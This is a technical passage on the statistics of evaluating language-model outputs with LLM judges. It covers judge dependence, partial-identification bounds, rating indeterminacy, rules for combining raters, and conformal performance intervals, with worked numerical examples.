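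In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of the label-free accuracy estimate rose from 0.85 to 3.4 points as the dependence between three judges rose from zero to 0.231. The average error of an AIPW estimate with human labels for a random 10% of the cases stayed between 0.6 and 1 point. They cite an earlier analysis of web-agent judges that found dependence of 0.41 to 0.70 among trajectories of similar length and the same true outcome. If the two scales are comparable, the simulated errors are on the low side.

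A latent class model that wrongly assumes independence may still be better than no model. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found that this mistake caused bias and poor coverage, but that treating one imperfect test as the truth was much worse. In the worked example, both mistaken estimates, 56.5% and 63.7%, are also closer to 60% than the raw 66%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence between judges explicitly, which replaces the independence assumption with an assumption about the form of that dependence.

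### Bounds instead of a point

An evaluator who can't defend either assumption can report a range, found by identifying every value of the target that is compatible with the data and the assumptions the evaluator is willing to make. This is called partial identification.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that without assumptions, the accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, however many judge verdicts there are. The judges might produce the same pattern of verdicts on correct and incorrect answers, in which case the data would look the same whatever the accuracy. A 95% interval that allowed for this possibility would have to cover the whole range at least 90% of the time.

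Limits on the judge's error rates narrow the range. If the judge's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b, and it passes a share p of the answers, then

(p + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ p/a.

For the judge in the worked example, with limits of 0.9 and 0.7, the range is 51.4% to 73.3%. The lower end is the accuracy if the judge passes every correct answer and 30% of the incorrect ones. The upper end is the accuracy if it passes 90% of the correct answers and no incorrect ones. The Rogan–Gladen estimator gives a single value, 60%, because it assumes the rates equal 0.9 and 0.7, while the range assumes only that they are at least that high.

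These bounds also work for a panel's combined score, however dependent the judges are. Chen and colleagues advise recording which judge gave which verdict instead of only counting votes, since two passes from reliable judges are better evidence than two from unreliable ones. In their example of labelling toxic text with three models, this roughly halved the width of the range. But the bounds still require the limits a and b, which usually come from human labels.

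Ameur and colleagues limit the dependence instead. The evaluator sets a limit on how far the observed moments could be from the values expected under independence, and keeps every accuracy consistent with that limit. In one simulated example, the true accuracy was 52.5%, and the equations that assume independence gave 50.2%. The full limit gave a range of 41.3% to 59.7%, and halving the limit narrowed the range to 45.7% to 54.7%.

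In the worked example, suppose the observed covariances are 0.1164 and shared errors could have added between 0 and 0.03 to each. If T is exact, the accuracy lies between 56.5% and 60%. If T could also be off by 0.01 in either direction, about as much as the persuasive answers change it, the range is roughly 50% to 69%. Sampling error widens it further. We cannot tell from the judges' verdicts which limit is right, so Ameur and colleagues require the limit to come from human calibration, separate experiments or a range fixed in advance.

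### Mistakes and defensible answers

Some of the judges' apparent errors may come from the human labels. Random labeling mistakes do not explain the correlations, because when Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, the average correlation changed only from 0.208 to 0.226. Questions with more than one reasonable answer are harder to rule out as a cause. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels. It lists shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters as possible reasons, but its data could not separate them.

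A labelling mistake is a grade that the rater would change after a careful second look. Such mistakes bias the score just as a judge's errors do. If people mislabel 5% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones, a model with 90% accuracy gets a score of 86%. People can regrade a random subset to estimate the error rates, and the Rogan–Gladen formula can then correct the human average.

Reviewing a label again does not settle a question with several defensible answers. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied what happens when raters must still choose one option. Suppose 20% of raters think only a pass is reasonable, 30% think only a fail is, and 50% would accept either. If the last group chooses a pass 60% of the time, half of all the grades are passes. Suppose a judge finds the same options reasonable equally often,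 but chooses a pass only 20% of the time when it would accept either. It then passes the answer in 30% of its runs. The forced choices make the judge look stricter than the raters, although it differs from them only in how often it chooses a pass when either grade is acceptable.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, such as whether a summary is fluent or a claim is consistent with its source. They picked the best judge by each of several agreement measures, then checked how well it reproduced the decisions and overall rates implied by the sets of options people would consider reasonable. Judges picked using the usual measures, which are based on forced choices, performed up to 31% worse than those picked using the full sets. For the fluency of summaries, using one such measure led to the choice of GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which added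 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. The data sets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate a range of possible human sets, and the results show how large the problem can be rather than its usual size.

The first recommendation is to remove the ambiguity from the task, for example by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters when to use it. If that is impossible, raters should mark every option they consider reasonable. If forced-choice data already exists, an evaluator can collect both kinds of rating on a small sample and estimate how one translates into the other; 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as complete data. An evaluator who has only forced choices should compare the judge's distribution of grades with the human distribution instead of with a single majority label.

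### How the rule for combining raters changes the target

Guerdan and colleagues argue that their results also cast doubt on PPI, which relies on forced-choice labels. PPI remains unbiased for the average of those labels, but readers may want a different number. Suppose a model's 1,000 answers fall into four groups:

| Answers | Raters who choose a pass | Raters who would accept a pass |
|---|---|---|
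| 450 | 100% | 100% |
| 150 | 60% | 90% |
| 150 | 30% | 60% |
| 250 | 0% | 0% |

The model's score then depends on the rule:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of answers that every rater passes | 45% |
| Average share of raters who choose a pass | 58.5% |
| Share of answers that most raters pass | 60% |
| Average share of raters who would accept a pass | 67.5% |
| Share of answers that most raters would accept as a pass | 75% |

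A judge that passes 66% of these answers is 6 percentage points too lenient by the majority rule and 9 points too strict by the last rule. Evaluators can't use a statistical method to decide which rule is right, so they have to choose one before measuring the judge's bias and report which one they chose.

The rule also determines how disagreement among raters affects the interval. If the score estimates the average share of raters who would pass an answer, disagreement is ordinary noise. The variance formula for repeated answers applies, with raters in place of repeats and π, the share of raters who would pass a given answer, in place of the model's chance of a pass. In this example, Var(π) is 0.175 and the disagreement term E[π(1 − π)] is 0.0675. Grading 200 answers once each gives an interval of plus or minus 6.8 points. Using three raters per answer narrows it only to 6.2, while spreading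 the same 600 grades over 600 answers narrows it to 3.9.

For the majority rule, disagreement also causes bias, because a few raters may not reflect the majority of all raters. The target is 60%, but single grades average 58.5%, the majority of three raters averages 58.0%, and the majority of nine averages 57.5%. Extra raters make the bias worse at first because they settle the 30% answers as fails faster than the 60% answers as passes. The pass rate under the majority rule is therefore much harder to estimate than the average share, and requires either many raters on the disputed answers or a model of how π varies.

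### Can a panel replace people?

Supporters of panels point out that people disagree too. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts labelled a sample of the judged outputs. The judges' agreement with the experts' combined labels was within the range of agreement between pairs of experts, and the paper cites this as support for letting the judges score the whole benchmark. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) uses the majority verdict of three judges and argues that their high agreement makes the verdict a stable measurement. Kohli cites a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which panels of smaller models outperformed single large judges on six data sets.

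Panels reduce the quirks of individual judges, but none of this evidence rules out a shared bias, because people's disagreements may cancel out while the judges' all go in the same direction. Checking the direction requires human labels, such as those from the five experts. Kohli's best single judge did about as well as the panel on one data set and 6.5 points better on another, but finding the best judge also requires labels.

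Judges can also agree with each other while applying the wrong definition. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined a judge that counted false statements against AI agents even when the agents were only reporting what other agents had said. Three new judges largely agreed with the original verdicts when they counted every mention of a false statement, with a kappa of 0.65 to 0.72 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). When they counted only what the agent itself asserted, kappa fell to 0.36–0.41. Adding more judges with the original instructions would have increased the apparent consensus without correcting the definition.

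The case for human labels is therefore stronger when the target is the score people would give. A latent-class estimate depends on an independence assumption that the evaluator can't verify without labels. If the evaluator has a random sample of labels, the assumption is no longer needed. Ameur and colleagues recommend random human labelling as the default and the panel as a sensitivity analysis.

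A panel can also narrow the interval obtained from the same number of labels if the evaluator uses the panel's majority verdict as the judge's grade in power-tuned PPI. Three conditionally independent judges like the one in the worked example would have a majority sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.78. With 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels, the panel's interval would be plus or minus 4.7 points, compared with 5.6 for one judge. With 50 labels, the panel's interval would be about plus or minus 9 points. If the judges share mistakes, the interval may be wider, but the estimate remains unbiased.

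## Performance intervals for a single output

Someone deciding whether to use one particular summary needs a performance interval for that summary's own score, which the corrections for averages can't provide.

*PIE* (Hsu, Braylan and colleagues, 2025) defines performance interval estimation as predicting an output's score together with an interval for that score. The actual score is the grade that a person, a judge or a metric that uses a reference answer would give. The predictor has no such grade for a new output, so it has to learn from past outputs with known scores.

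Performance intervals make little sense for pass/fail grades, where the only possible ranges are "pass", "fail" and "either". The judge in the worked example is wrong on 18% of answers, so a 90% range built from its verdicts would be "either" every time. A probability is more useful. For example, an answer that this judge passes has an 82% chance of being correct. *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* estimates such probabilities with a logistic regression on features that need only query access to the model. For long answers, though, a single probability is ambiguous. Hsu and colleagues, citing earlier work, point out that 80% could mean an 80% chance that the answer is entirely right or certainty that it is 80% right.

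### Why more data does not narrow it

Suppose human scores on a scale from 1 to 5 have a standard deviation of 1, and a judge's grades have a correlation of 0.6 with them. The best straight-line prediction from the judge's grade then has errors with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.6²), or 0.8. For an output with an average judge grade, the variance of the gap between the predicted and actual score is

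0.8² × (1 + 1/n),

where n is the number of labelled outputs used to fit the line. The 1/n is uncertainty about the line, which shrinks with more data. The 1 is the output's own distance from the line, and labels on other outputs can't reduce it. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped, the 95% intervals are:

| Labelled outputs | Average score of all outputs with this judge grade | Score of one such output |
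|---|---|---|
| 16 | ±0.43 | ±1.77 |
| 200 | ±0.11 | ±1.58 |
| 10,000 | ±0.02 | ±1.57 |

Only a better predictor would make the intervals in the last column much narrower. Without the judge's grade, the interval would be ±1.96. A correlation of 0.6 makes it a fifth narrower, and a correlation of 0.87 would make it half as wide.

Averaging the endpoints of many such intervals does not give a confidence interval for the mean. With 1,000 new outputs, the averaged endpoints would lie 1.57 points on either side of the mean prediction, but the outputs' mean score would be within 0.05 points of it 95% of the time, because independent errors mostly cancel.

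Dividing the width by √1,000 isn't safe either, because the judge's scores may be too high or too low on average. If the new outputs come from a model that the judge overrates by 0.3 points, the single-output intervals still contain about 93% of the scores, close to the nominal rate. But the mean prediction is also 0.3 points too high, so an interval of ±0.05 around it doesn't contain the true mean. An interval for the mean requires a direct estimate of the mean error, which prediction-powered inference provides.

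### Confidence, consistency and the judge's own interval

Hsu and colleagues compared two kinds of predictor on 11 datasets of summaries, translations, code, function calls and answers to questions. Llama 3.2 11B, a small open model, wrote three answers to each question. The target scores ran from 0 to 1 and came from automatic metrics, many of which used another language model to grade the answers with a reference answer.

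One kind of predictor was a regression on signals of the answering model's confidence. The model can state its confidence as a percentage, with the answer or in a separate call. Another signal is how consistent its answers are when it answers several times, since a model that is guessing will probably give different answers. Hsu and colleagues tried five measures of consistency across three answers. The best, the degree matrix, reflects how similar the answers are in meaning. A cruder one counts the distinct meanings among them.

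The other predictor was a judge, the same Llama model. It read 4 to 16 scored examples and then stated a score and a 95% interval for the new output. The first version of the paper, from September 2025, gives these averages over 27 combinations of dataset and metric:

| Predictor | Typical error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on the degree matrix | 0.14 | 79% |
| Regression on word overlap between answers | 0.14 | 74% |
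| Regression on the number of distinct meanings | 0.16 | 5% |
| Regression on confidence stated with the answer | 0.15 | 6% |
| Regression on confidence stated separately | 0.15 | 16% |
| Judge with 4 to 16 examples | 0.22–0.23 | 51–53% |

The paper's text gives the judge's error as 0.29 and implies coverage of about 44%, but the entries in its results tables average to the figures above. The abstract of the January 2026 revision calls the regression intervals well calibrated, but intervals with 79% coverage are not.

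The very low coverage probably comes from the regression method. Hsu and colleagues used a random forest, which averages many decision trees fitted to different resamples of the data, and they measured uncertainty by how much the trees disagreed. When many outputs share the same stated confidence, every tree predicts roughly their average score, so the trees agree even if single scores fall far from that average. Switching to XGBoost, another tree method, greatly improved coverage but worsened other measures.

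*CLEAR* (2025), a method for regression in general, separately estimates the uncertainty due to limited data and the noise in single outcomes, then combines the two using weights. Over 17 datasets, its intervals were on average 28% and 17% narrower than those of two methods that each relied on only one of these components.

Even the best signal was only moderately informative. Its correlation with the scores averaged 0.49, which cuts the typical error by about 13% compared with always predicting the average score. Signals that barely correlated with the scores had errors of 0.15 or 0.16, so the judge did worse than a constant guess. A small error can also mean that the scores hardly vary, as with the fluency of summaries, where the regression's error was 0.02 although the correlation was just 0.08.

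The regression's only input was a consistency value shared by all three answers to a question, so it gave all three the same score and interval. Those predictions can flag questions on which the model is unreliable, but they can't identify the best of the three answers.

The regression's error levelled off at 0.17 after only about 16 examples, compared with 0.22 for a judge shown 16 examples. Training on the full sets, which had hundreds or thousands of outputs, reduced the error to 0.14.

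The judge's poor results may not apply to stronger models, because the judge was an 11-billion-parameter model that mostly graded its own answers. On human ratings of GPT-4's answers, the same model had errors of 0.32 to 0.34 as a judge, while a regression on the model's stated confidence had an error of 0.26.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

None of those predictors reached the stated 95% coverage. Split conformal prediction corrects this by setting the interval width from errors observed on a calibration set. It requires no assumptions about the error distribution or how the judge works.

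Suppose a judge and a person have both graded 200 outputs from 1 to 5. The evaluator records the absolute difference between the two grades for each output:

| Difference | Outputs | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 | 80 | 170 |
| 2 | 25 | 195 |
| 3 | 5 | 200 |

For coverage of 1 − α with n calibration outputs, the evaluator sorts the differences from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 200 calibration outputs and 90% coverage, the position is 201 × 0.9 = 180.9, which rounds up to 181, and the 181st difference is 2. The interval for a new output extends 2 points on either side of the judge's grade, stopping at the ends of the scale. A grade of 4 gives an interval from 2 to 5, while a grade of 3 gives an interval that covers the whole scale and so provides no information.

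The method assumes that the 200 calibration outputs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new output's difference is then equally likely to take any of the 201 ranks, so the chance that it is no larger than the 181st smallest calibration difference is at least 181/201, just over 90%.

If no two differences were equal, coverage would also be at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), or 90.5%. But whole-number grades produce many ties, so the interval here would contain about 97% of human grades. An 80% interval would use the 161st difference, which is 1, so a grade of 4 would give an interval of 3 to 5.

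A 95% interval requires at least 19 calibration outputs, because with fewer, the required position is past the end of the list. Sixteen examples were enough for Hsu and colleagues' regression, but they would be too few to calibrate its intervals this way.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over outputs. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are short and their intervals contain the human score 95% of the time, while the intervals for long answers contain it only 45% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45%, or 90%, so the guarantee holds even though the intervals for long answers miss the human score 55% of the time. Calibrating long answers separately would fix this if enough of them had human scores.

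The coverage is also an average over calibration sets. With 200 labels and no ties, the coverage from one set would usually be between about 86% and 94%. Exchangeability fails if the calibration outputs came from an older model or easier questions, as it does for the corrections of averages.

In the basic method, every interval extends the same distance from the judge's grade. Gupta and Kumar, in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), applied it to SummEval and treated the number of grades in each interval as a sign of how reliable the judge was on that summary. Width had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the judge's error over 1,918 cases. But under their formula, one judge's intervals on one criterion differ in width only where the end of the scale cuts them off, so a grade of 3 gets a wide interval and a grade of 5 a narrow one. The correlation therefore shows that errors varied with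 the grade, or between judges and criteria, but it isn't evidence that the method detected difficult summaries.

Conformalized quantile regression can give intervals of different widths to outputs with the same grade. A regression fitted on separate data predicts the 5th and 95th percentiles of the human score from features such as the judge's probability for each grade. On the calibration set, the evaluator measures how far each human score falls outside its predicted range, using negative distances for scores inside the range. The evaluator then sorts these distances and takes the value at the same position as before. If that value is 0.2, the evaluator extends each new predicted range by 0.2 at both ends, so 3.2 to 4.6 becomes 3.0 to 4.8, and 1.9 to 4.4 becomes 1.7 to 4.6.

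### Conformal intervals for real judges

In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared nine conformal methods on grades from three judges. The methods used the log-probabilities that the judge assigned to each grade from 1 to 5 when it wrote its grade. This takes only one run per output, but the judge's provider must reveal those probabilities. The data were 1,600 news summaries from SummEval, 1,400 dialogue summaries and four sets of about 200 reasoning answers. The researchers randomly split the outputs 30 times, using half for calibration and half for testing, with a target coverage of 90%.

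These methods return endpoints such as 2.2 and 3.9, which are not possible grades on a whole-number scale. Sheng and colleagues move each endpoint to a possible grade, a step they call boundary adjustment. Shrinking this interval to the single grade 3 doesn't reduce coverage, because the parts cut off contain no whole grade. Expanding it to the range 2–4 can raise coverage but never lower it. In SummEval, the human score is the average of three raters, so the possible values are a third of a point apart.

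The table shows results for GPT-4o mini with R2CCP, the method that Sheng and colleagues found to balance width and coverage best. The whole scale is 4 points wide.

| Outputs graded | Average width after adjustment | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, consistency | 0.68 | 91% | 92% |
| Summaries, fluency | 0.91 | 89% | 91% |
| Summaries, relevance | 1.97 | 90% | 93% |
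| Summaries, coherence | 2.62 | 90% | 93% |
| Reasoning, e-SNLI | 1.71 | 84% | 90% |
| Reasoning, GSM8K | 2.09 | 85% | 87% |
| Reasoning, DROP | 2.41 | 85% | 89% |
| Reasoning, CosmosQA | 2.93 | 86% | 89% |

The adjustment raised coverage with almost no change in average width, because many human scores lay just beyond an endpoint. The intervals for fluency were narrow, but their midpoints had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the human fluency scores. They must therefore be narrow mainly because those scores vary little, so their narrowness is not evidence of a good judge.

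Sheng and colleagues suggest that coverage fell short on the reasoning sets because the sets are small. Small calibration sets make coverage vary more between splits, but the guarantee holds at any size, so average coverage over 30 splits should still be close to 90% or above. The fitting probably broke the method's conditions, perhaps by using the same outputs to train the regression and to measure its errors. An ordinal method did far worse, covering only 14% of GPT-4o mini's fluency scores. An evaluator should therefore check coverage on held-out labels even when the method has a proven guarantee.

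Coverage can also be high because the intervals are too wide to be useful. Quantile regression covered 95% to 97% of the reasoning scores with GPT-4o mini, but its intervals were 3.0 to 3.8 points wide. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) found the same problem with a judge of images and text. Three of eight methods returned nearly the full scale, and after boundary adjustment the quantile regression methods gave every output an interval from 1 to 5. Another method gave narrower intervals, but they were still 2.97 points wide, with 88% coverage.

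*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combines several judges' intervals for the same output by averaging their lower ends and their upper ends. The averaged interval has no coverage guarantee, so Liu applies one more conformal correction using a fresh set of labelled outputs. This set is 10% of the data, or about 20 outputs in the reasoning sets. With so few outputs, coverage could easily be anywhere from 75% to 99%. The average gives more weight to judges that have tended to agree with the others, so a judge that is right when the rest are wrong loses influence. The final correction protects coverage from this, but the interval may be wider than necessary.

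### The midpoint as a score

Sheng and colleagues also tried replacing the judge's grade with the midpoint of the interval. For fluency, this cut GPT-4o mini's mean squared error from 3.91 to 0.44. Most of this gain came from removing a consistent error, since the raw grades missed the human scores by nearly 2 points on average. Some gain was to be expected because the midpoint, unlike the raw grade, draws on human labels through the calibration set. For coherence, midpoints ranked the summaries no better than an average of the grades weighted by the judge's probabilities, with a rank correlation of 0.51 for both.

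The midpoint estimates the mean human score only if the scores are spread evenly around it, so an average of midpoints may still be biased. Showing the judge the interval and asking it to grade again was less useful. When the first grade lay outside the interval, the judge often kept it, mainly because it could give only whole grades. When allowed to give grades in between, the judge often changed its grade to the nearest end of the interval.

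### Deciding what people should check

These intervals are most clearly useful for deciding which outputs a person should check. Suppose the pass mark is 3 and the evaluator uses the judge with 200 calibration outputs. With 80% intervals, grades of 4 and 5 are safely above the mark and a grade of 1 is safely below it, so a person checks the outputs graded 2 or 3. With 90% intervals, only a grade of 5 is safely above the mark, and a person checks all the other outputs. If the evaluator also wants to use these checks to estimate the model's average score, every output needs a known chance of being checked.

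Often the only concern is that an output is worse than its grade suggests. A one-sided interval then gives a tighter lower bound, because it ignores cases where the judge was too harsh. If the judge was too generous by 2 points or more on 17 of the 200 outputs, and by exactly 1 point on 46, the 181st smallest signed error is 1. A grade of 4 therefore has a 90% lower bound of 3, compared with 2 for the two-sided interval.

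The guarantee is weaker when an evaluator acts only on the outputs with the highest bounds. Suppose an evaluator calculates 95% lower bounds for 1,000 outputs and publishes the 200 whose bound is at least 4. About 50 of the 1,000 bounds will be too high, and in the worst case all 50 belong to published outputs, which is a quarter of those published. Having people grade a random sample of the published outputs would show how often their bounds are too high.

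Rare failures are even harder to assess. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, Li, Wu and colleagues found that both language models and crowdworkers struggled to pick out poor texts, although the models did better overall. A method with 95% coverage could miss the score of every output in the worst 5%. An evaluator looking for those outputs needs enough of them in the calibration set to measure their coverage separately.
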